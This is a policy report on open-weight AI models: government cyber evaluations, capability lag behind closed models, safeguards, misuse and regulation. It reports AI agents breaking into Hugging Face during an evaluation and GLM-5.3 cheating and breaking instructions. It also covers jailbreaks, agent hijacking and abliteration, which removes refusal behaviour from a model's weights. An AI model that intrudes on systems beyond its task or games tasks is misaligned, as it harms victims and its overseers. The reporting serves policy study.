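Casper and colleagues also consider technical ways to release a model in stages. A developer could let users run most of a model on their own machines and keep the remaining layers on its server. But users might be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and constant communication with the server would slow the model down. Encryption could in principle let people run a model without being able to read its weights, but existing systems handle only models with tens of millions of weights, far fewer than even the small models in *Deep Ignorance* have.

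## Tests and observation of released open models

Few developers publish the results of attacks on their own open-weight models, so much of what outsiders know about these models' dangerous abilities comes from tests after release. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have run several of these tests, mostly on hacking.

### The UK comparison on cyber tasks

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is the UK AI Security Institute's first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. For the July 2026 comparison, the institute tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June. Each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

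The main test had 70 short tasks, each on a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen needed only a technical background, 25 needed one to three years of security experience, 19 needed three to ten years, and eight needed more than ten. Models had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

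The institute also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time. V4-Pro's result implies a longer lag than the headline estimate of four to seven months, which leaves this result out.

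AISI gives the ranges, which are simulated networks, less weight because it has fewer of them. A model can also stall because it can't break into one machine or because it loses track of a long plan, and the results don't show which. The ranges have no defenders, so success in one doesn't mean a model could break into a well-guarded company.

In unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months, so it concludes that the gap has narrowed. Two models are weak evidence of a trend. But the testers made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. They also warn against extending the result beyond hacking. A four-month lag in hacking does not show how soon an open-weight model will match a closed one in biology.

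The open-weight models were cheaper to run. At list prices before DeepSeek's August increase, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro is weaker than Opus, but about 71 attempts with it would cost the same as one with Opus. Refusals barely hindered the testing. V4-Pro refused a few of the short tasks, and the testers got past this by asking again.

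### How much time restricted access buys

Closed developers' filters reach nearly all use of a dangerous ability only until an open-weight model has it too. If restricted access is the only barrier, the protection lasts about as long as the capability lag:

time gained = date an open-weight model matches the ability − date defenders get the closed model

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and offered it only to selected defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, an equivalent would arrive between August and November 2026.

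Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, consider it comparable to Mythos Preview at building attacks. On ExploitBench, a public test built on flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit (a working attack on a flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). A difference of six could easily be due to chance. By this test, restricting access to Mythos Preview gave defenders about four months before a comparable open model was released.

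Epoch AI's wider index of hacking ability gives a longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that means January or February, before Mythos Preview was public. Epoch sells no models, while Anthropic sells a competing closed model and so has a reason to stress the danger of an open one. But both results could be right, since a model can catch up at one skill while trailing on average. Defenders have to prepare for whichever dangerous skill arrives first, so they may be too relaxed if they rely on the average lag.

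They also need time to use what they learn:

time to spare = time gained − time needed to find, repair and install

Suppose a supplier takes two months to find and fix a flaw, and a hospital takes three more to install the update. The hospital has two months to spare if the lag is seven months, but is exposed for a month if the lag is four.

Security fixes can help attackers, because a published fix reveals where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this on six recent releases of Mozilla's Firefox browser. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, and built working attacks with about $1,000 of computing. Finding flaws early with a closed model is therefore useful only if the fixes reach users quickly.

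Restricted access can also fail before an open-weight model catches up. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April with safeguards against dangerous cyber requests. In six hours of expert work, the UK institute found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) that worked universally, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version. A closed developer can at least repair such a flaw, and the time open-weight models take to catch up then matters again.

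The length of the lag also depends on what counts as matching. In July, the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts its average progress through The Last Ones at step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, about three months after GPT-5.5 did so in April. This was the first success by an open-weight model, though the best closed models succeeded in six or seven runs out of ten.

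For an attacker who can keep trying, a first success may matter more than reliability. If each run has a one-in-ten chance and the runs are independent, ten runs give a good chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 40%. A real network might also detect and block the attacker after the first failure.

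Defenders could gain more time if closed developers gave them access sooner, or if open-weight developers held back their weights while defenders made repairs. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 from 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which left only 11 days. The lag between closed and open-weight models could also grow. AISI cautions that its result cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. At least one, GLM-5.3, appears to have come close.

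### American evaluations of Chinese models

The Trump administration has directed CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, to evaluate leading Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes CAISI's September 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best, though the models tested are now old.

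The differences in safeguards were larger. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey instructions an attacker had planted to hijack them. NIST published these results with a statement from the Commerce Secretary that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The statement is a reason to check the agency's conclusions against other evidence, though the tests may still be sound.

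Later in 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking. The model solved 40% of the tasks on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

In 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. It ran nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to these tests before seeing the results, and two of them used questions that DeepSeek could not have trained on. To combine them, CAISI used a method from school testing, which treats models as students and estimates each model's ability θ and each task's difficulty δ together:

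chance of solving the task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800:

10^((1,260 − 800) ÷ 400) ≈ 14

On a task that DeepSeek's V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek had described its model as three to six months behind, and CAISI thinks the tests DeepSeek chose to publish suggest a gap of only about two months. A buyer who relied on the developer's tests would expect much more from the model than CAISI found.

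CAISI's newer report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), like the UK comparison, found GLM-5.2 similar at hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On ExploitBench, where a model earns points for each stage of an attack on any of 41 flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%.

| Open-weight model | Evaluator | What the tests covered | Estimated lag |
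|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI | Five fields together | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All fields together | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Hacking | 6–7 months |

These estimates are longer than the average of about four months for general ability that Mozilla took from Epoch, except on short hacking tasks and in CAISI's hacking tests. The exceptions suggest that open-weight models may be closest to closed ones in hacking, where misuse is a serious concern.

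In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building attacks without any stated bad purpose. It answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did, and fewer than other Chinese models. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI's results may differ from CAISI's mainly because CAISI's 30 hacking requests stated their harmful purpose.

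No public hijacking attack worked on GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests. The model also held out longer against attacks tailored to it than other open-weight models did, though not as long as closed American models. This looks much better than DeepSeek's result in 2025, but CAISI changed its tests in between, so the improvement can't be measured exactly.

CAISI ran the American models with their companies' filters on and the Chinese models without any added filters. This comparison is fair for a company choosing between a Claude subscription and its own copy of GLM, but less fair for judging how well each developer trained its model to refuse, because the American models' results partly reflect their filters.

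Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated attempts using simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude with its filters on. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages after what it described as safety evaluations, so either those evaluations missed the weakness or the company accepted it. Anthropic has an interest in the result, so an independent check would help. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security firm Irregular also tested the model and recorded some successful multistage attacks. In separate tests, the model broke instructions. Cheating complicates any estimate of the lag, because a model that finds the answer by a forbidden shortcut may look more skilled than it is.

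### What developers publish about risk

CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on hacking, hijacking or safeguards. This is common. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models from 2025 to April 2026. It proposed ways of testing that account for the particular risks of open release, and checked whether developers had used four of them. Developers had used all four for one family and none for most families.

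The review can't establish how much testing happens, because developers may test models and keep the results private. Customers, however, can't tell whether a developer ran tests it didn't publish either. The review also gives a little-used model family the same weight as Qwen, and its coverage ends before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

An older survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found no tamper-resistant safeguards in the released weights of Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick or xAI's Grok 1. Lab results on filtering training data had therefore made little visible difference to these models by November 2025.

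### Modified copies and misuse

Modified models that no longer refuse requests may appear on a hub under a label such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". Abliteration means finding the internal pattern that leads a model to refuse and removing it from the weights. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers did this to GLM-5.3 and that the altered model still performed most of its normal tasks.

Hugging Face's totals for derived models, such as the 170,000 based on Qwen, don't separate uncensored versions from a clinic's note-taking model or a compressed copy for laptops. Counting the models labeled "uncensored" would be a poor measure of danger, because the count would rise by ten if a hobbyist uploaded one model at ten levels of compression but wouldn't change if a criminal group removed a model's safeguards for its own use. Many people also want an uncensored model for writing fiction, or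 because the original refuses harmless medical questions.

The clearest documented misuse of openly shared models involves image models used to imitate real people without their consent. There is much less public evidence about the misuse of language models. It includes allegations that Llama was used for Chinese military purposes, but allegations about a few users can't show how often people misuse a model downloaded millions of times.

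The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which AI agents broke into the company's systems, illustrates why the record is thin. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published during the investigation, Hugging Face said it didn't know whether the attacker had used a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open-weight one. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during an evaluation. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to Fortune (2026).

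If the agents had run on a private copy of GLM, no developer would have had logs to check. This biases the public record towards closed models. For example, suppose there are 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with self-hosted ones. If developers of closed models identify half of the first group from their logs, and investigators identify the model in only five of the second, the record will show 50 cases against five. A reader might conclude that attackers use closed models ten times as often, when they use both equally.

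The bias is limited because victims would still notice the attacks. A large wave of successful attacks should show up in crime reports and insurance claims, even if nobody could identify the model used. It would still be unclear how much the model contributed, since a skilled attacker might have succeeded without it.

### Hugging Face's use of an open model in its own defence

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate that same attack. The company needed to separate real actions from decoys in a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents, and to find out what the agents had touched and which passwords they had taken. It first tried closed models, but they blocked the requests because a log full of attack commands looks much the same whether it comes from a victim or an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and says it finished in hours what would usually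 take days.

In the company's later technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the investigators say open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, helped them decipher most of the hidden instructions the agents had used. They reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

Only the refusals led Hugging Face to switch to GLM-5.2, though it also cites a second benefit, which is that neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left its own systems. The first statement refers to "frontier models" and "providers" in general, while Fortune's later report identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work" but apparently not all of it. The case is therefore stronger evidence about Anthropic's safeguards in July 2026 than about closed models as a group. Anthropic had resumed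 selling Fable 5 on 1 July with an extra cybersecurity filter, but the filter may be unrelated to the refusals.

The open model GLM-5.2 had a documented role in investigating the intrusion, which some retellings exaggerate. Hugging Face says that an AI system sorting its security alerts helped detect the intrusion, but doesn't name the model behind that system. Hugging Face distributes open-weight models, so the story is good for its business, but its conclusion was modest. It advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, and wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

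Hugging Face's experience shows that safeguards can block a victim in an emergency and that an open-weight model can help instead, but one case can't show how often this happens. Finding out would require asking a large sample of security teams how many requests closed models had refused, how much time they had lost and whether an open-weight model had helped. The government tests are systematic, but they measure only what a model can do to a simulated network. They don't measure how many people use it to attack real networks or how much the same ability helps defenders. Comparing Hugging Face's experience with GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench can't settle whether the model's release did more good than harm.

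Closed developers could reduce the refusals by vetting security teams in advance. OpenAI already has a programme that lets approved users make cyber requests it refuses from others. A hospital that had never applied would still face refusals during an attack, and even an approved team would have to send its stolen passwords to an outside company. Running an open-weight model avoids both problems, provided the hospital has the machines and someone who knows how to use them.

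## The record of laws, proposals and industry positions

Governments have had to make policy without knowing whether releases such as GLM-5.2 do more good than harm. In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to take two closed models offline. Over the next two months, US officials considered several measures against Chinese open-weight models but adopted none.

### From Kimi K3 to the retreat

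In April 2026, before Kimi K3 appeared, two House committees opened an investigation into the growing adoption of Chinese models. The House Committee on Homeland Security announced it in *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). The two committees wrote first to Airbnb, which runs a customer-service agent on Qwen, and to Anysphere, which built a coding model for its tool Cursor on a version of Kimi.

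Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises reporting by the New York Times.

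The dates limit how much Fable 5 could have contributed to Kimi K3. Because of the June suspension, customers had access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks before Kimi K3 came out. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers late in training, but by then it had probably trained most of the model. In February, Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of distilling its older models, which were available for much longer.

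The White House chief of staff, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spent weeks debating a response. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. Officials also discussed which models federal agencies should be allowed to use. Lawfare mentions the idea of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. ChinaTechNews's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, also lists cybersecurity warnings that would discourage companies from using the models without forbidding it.

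Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that OpenAI and Anthropic would lock in their own lead by persuading the White House to act. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to defend open models. He posted an industry letter that month in which the signatories asked lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". The final number of signatories is uncertain. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* counts two dozen, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM. Lawfare says more than 230 other companies and organisations joined the three best-known signatories, but The Decoder gives that number as the membership of an alliance that Nvidia launched for open security tools.

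The administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. Lobbying was probably not the only reason, since Xi Jinping was due in Washington in September and industry officials expected no tough measures before his visit. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the government had still not put the Chinese developers on its trade blacklist.

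In November officials were considering a milder step, which would require American companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb replied that it uses only a few such models and runs them all through approved American providers. Disclosure would show who uses these models better than surveys do. But it would mostly cover companies with customers and a reputation to protect, which are the least likely to misuse a model. The government might also have had to disclose its own use, since Reuters had found a federal website using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

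CAISI has tested several Chinese open-weight models, including Kimi K3, so the suggestion that federal testing leaves them out is wrong if it refers to CAISI. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that CAISI called GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. But CAISI can't require a Chinese developer to fix the problems it finds. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

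### What export controls can still reach

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The events of 2026 give some idea of where those chokepoints are.

In June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, explains in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, under what is known as the deemed export rule. The order worked because Anthropic controlled access to its models, whereas a similar letter could not have stopped people from using Kimi K3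 once its weights were public.

In January 2025 the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of certain closed models but excluded any model whose weights were public, according to a LessWrong essay also titled *The Open-Weight Paradox*. McGuire says the Trump administration isn't enforcing those controls.

Extending export controls to American open-weight models would do little about Chinese ones. Just Security points out that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy, which would end open access, and that export controls hardly affect misuse within the United States. A licensing system might also face a constitutional challenge. It is unclear whether weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless.

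| Measure | Where it acts | Status in late November 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence for use of a closed model | The developer's service | Commerce used it against Anthropic in June | Published weights |
| Sanctions or a trade blacklist | Dealings with the Chinese developer | Considered but not adopted | Copies people already have |
| Liability or a ban for hosts | American hosts and cloud companies | Considered but not adopted | Foreign hosts and self-hosting |
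| Public disclosure | Companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion | Anyone willing to hide their use |
| Limits on remote access to chips | Data centres outside China | In force since 16 November | Models already trained |

The Entity List, a trade blacklist, mainly restricts what others may supply to a listed company. An American who downloads published weights supplies nothing to the company, so the list is a weaker tool against open weights than some accounts suggest. ChinaTechNews, for example, says that a listing would effectively block American access to a laboratory's technology without a licence. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy American technology and might frighten its customers away. Sanctions could go further and forbid Americans to deal with Moonshot at all, although it is less clear that they would stop a host from running weights it already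 had.

Rules for hosts would have more immediate effect, at least on models as large as Kimi K3, which few people can run themselves.

Commerce did tighten its controls on chips. Chinese developers had been renting restricted American chips in other countries' data centres. Under the November rule, overseas data centres serving companies from China and certain other countries must identify their end users, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. The rule could slow the training of the next Kimi model, but it can't affect copies of the current one.

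American chip policy has not been consistent, though. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chips to China.

Beijing has the most direct power over what Chinese laboratories publish. According to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*, its commerce ministry was reportedly discussing export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in July, possibly including limits on sending weights abroad. A proposal for new controls followed. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing can stop the supply of open models but isn't doing so now. If Beijing did stop it, American companies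 would keep the models they already had but lose access to later ones.

### Rules in Europe and the American states

The EU's AI Act applies to developers anywhere in the world who put a general-purpose model on the EU market. As adopted in 2024, it does not require developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. They must still publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy.

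This exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers of such models must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, explains that the Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Researchers commonly estimate that number by multiplying the weights by the training tokens and then by six. A model with 27 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would stay below the threshold:

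6 × 27 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.4 × 10^24

A model that runs on one consumer graphics card, where hosts cannot apply safety measures, can also fall outside the EU AI Act's strictest duties. The European Commission can still designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but it must decide model by model.

People who modify a model take on a developer's duties only if they change it significantly. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing safeguards takes far less. The attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06% as much text as their original training, less than 1/500 of that threshold. Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot because the most dangerous changes are among those that need the least computing. A company that sells a product built on a modified model can still face product liability,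 but this is unlikely to deter someone who alters a model for a private attack.

Enforcement against a foreign developer depends on what it has to lose in Europe. The Commission can fine developers and order them to withdraw a model from the market. Most developers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, though the Act exempts open-source developers whose models pose no systemic risk. Alibaba has European customers, so it has reason to comply. A laboratory that only uploads weights has less to lose, and an order to withdraw its model wouldn't delete existing copies. European regulators would then have to work through the hosts and businesses that use the model in Europe.

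State laws in the US have a similar limit. California, New York and Illinois regulate the safety of the most advanced models. California's law, SB 53, covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. It has no exemption for foreign developers or open weights. Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, but a smaller laboratory could publish an equally capable model and avoid the main duties. California would also struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no business in the state.

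Congress may override these laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a package by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would suspend, for three years, state rules on how developers build models. Those rules include a California requirement to publish summaries of training data, which outsiders lack for many open-weight models. One bill in the package, the FRONTIER Act, would instead make developers of the most capable models publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside audits. After Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan began reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws, according to Lau and colleagues. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes.

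### The arguments and the interests behind them

The main argument for restriction, which Özcan and colleagues stress, is that open release is permanent. Opponents answer that a ban can't recall the weights either. Gomes argues that restriction without a supervised alternative pushes people to private copies and foreign providers, where oversight is weakest. Whether that makes things worse depends on what hosts were doing before the ban. Take the imaginary model with 1,000 requests, of which 300 go to the developer's service, 500 to other hosts and 200 to private copies. Suppose a ban stops the hosts, and 350 of their requests move to closed models with filters while 150 move to private copies:

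requests that pass through a filter after the ban: 300 + 350 = 650, or 65%

The ban reduces the share from 80% if every host had been filtering, but more than doubles it from 30% if none had. Even then, the ban might do little about serious misuse, because the people with the most harmful requests would probably be among the 150.

Gomes offers two pieces of evidence for displacement. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and 69% of organisations in a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions, but they don't measure how many would seek out a banned open-weight model and how many would use something else.

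Closed weights don't guarantee safety either. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues, who weakened the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through the company's own service, for less than $0.20. But OpenAI could inspect the examples, refuse the job or delete the altered model, which it couldn't do if a customer altered a downloaded copy.

Open weights also let outsiders examine models and use them for defence. Townhall's *America Won’t Win the AI Race by Closing Itself Off* (2026) cites Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the company was attacked. But that case is a weak reason to publish every new model immediately, because defenders could use one that is several months old.

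Evidence beyond the industry letter supports the argument about power. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips used for AI, and an estimate that the US has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters. Most countries can't train a leading model, but they can adapt one that others have published. After the June order cut off Fable 5, France's President Macron warned American leaders about a country that could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. Published weights can't be recalled, which makes them hard to control but also protects their users from such an order. Those users still depend on someone else for the next model, as China's possible export controls show.

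Some American objections to open-weight models concern Chinese origin and would not apply to an American model. The Manhattan Institute cites a test by the security firm CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the prompt mentioned subjects such as Tibet. In a 2026 test by the consultancy Booz Allen, three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. These results don't prove sabotage, and there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a hidden trigger in a model. In CAISI's 2025 tests, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so open weights alone don't explain DeepSeek's poor results.

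Dean Ball of OpenAI, a former White House adviser, calls open weights "inherently decelerationist" because, he argues, they discourage investment in the most advanced models. The International Center for Law & Economics replies in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) that customers who still value the best models will pay for them, and that if customers switch, the extra ability was not worth the price to them. This reply is persuasive when a rival builds its own model, but less so when the rival copies one through distillation, because the original developer might then fail to recover the cost of research that customers do value. Closed developers can defend themselves against copying to some extent. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation histories in ways that helped extract Claude's reasoning.

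Each company's position largely matches its business:

- **OpenAI and Anthropic** sell closed models, and both plan to list their shares. They pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, according to the New York Times report. OpenAI told the newspaper that open and closed models both have a role and that the US needs a national framework.
- **Nvidia** sells chips to people who run open-weight models and has agreed to buy the largest hub for them.
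- **Microsoft, Google and Meta** sell computing, publish open-weight models or do both, and would lose ground if two closed developers came to dominate.
- **Andreessen Horowitz** invests in startups, for which free models reduce costs, though it also owns part of OpenAI.

In Mint's *To beat China, embrace open-source AI*, partners at Andreessen Horowitz blame American regulators for China's lead. They argue that proposals such as California's SB 1047, which would have made open-source developers monitor later uses of their models, scared American developers away from open release. The threat of regulation may have discouraged some developers, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Meta kept publishing Llama models through those years and Llama was still the open model American enterprises used most at the end of 2025.

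### Proposals to supply safer open models

Several proposals are meant to draw users away from Chinese models by offering better American ones. Hedlin wants the US to make safer open-weight models a national priority, and the Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) supports calls for more American open models.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would require the Commerce Department to identify what keeps people from using American open models and help remove those barriers. The department would also publish assessments of leading models from adversary countries and compare them with American models. The assessments would cover data security, censorship, safeguards and whether the models help with biological or other weapons. The bill passed a House subcommittee on 1 September, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes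 Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). It had been introduced five days earlier, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* lists it as still in committee. It will lapse in January 2027 unless the outgoing Congress passes it.

The summary from Evans's office describes no restrictions on using Chinese models. The assessments could still be useful, since many developers publish few safety results. However, the definition of an American model could be hard to apply. It requires that US persons develop the model and make it available, but many large American releases are modified Chinese models. Commerce would have to decide whether Nvidia's adaptation of a Qwen model counts as American.

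The House committees' investigation ended with a November report that calls for a more ambitious measure, a national open-weight initiative that would give American developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and the government as a customer. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, supports the plan but finds the report vague about the particular dangers of Chinese models. The report also recommends legal access to leading American models for training, which would amount to permitted distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably resist that because it would help competitors copy their work.

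The committees also described precautions that companies already take. DoorDash told them that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, and checks that nobody has altered the model files. These measures protect DoorDash from a faulty or manipulated model, whichever country it comes from.

The Manhattan Institute proposes that leading American laboratories release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations, in return for protection from antitrust law. The laboratories want Congress to grant this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. Developers currently can't plan around American open models because releases are voluntary and irregular. Licences are a further obstacle. Among models with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of Chinese releases carry one of two standard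 permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones.

The institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow. They must be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish and not so advanced that they give away a laboratory's most valuable work. The capability lag shows how narrow the range may be. If Chinese open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, and an American laboratory publishes a leading model's weights a year after launch, the release will be well behind its competitors:

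12 months − 4 months = 8 months behind the best Chinese open-weight model

To match them, the laboratory would have to publish within about four months of launch, and the evaluators would have to finish by then. Some customers would accept an older model to get an American supplier or clearer legal terms. But a model old enough to publish without much commercial loss may be too weak to attract many other customers.

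The schedule could also put pressure on the evaluators to approve models, because a laboratory that needs antitrust protection would want its model to pass and the government would want an American release to compete with China's. The evaluators would need to be free to reject a model without either side losing the benefits of the agreement. Once the weights were public, anyone could modify an American model as easily as a Chinese one.

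*Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan and colleagues puts more weight on safety, combining technical safeguards with common standards for release and preparation for misuse. Gomes instead favors controls built into chips, which, unlike the American proposals, could reach private copies of models. An international body similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities would supervise these controls, but it would need the cooperation of the US and China. Older chips without the controls would also remain in use for years.
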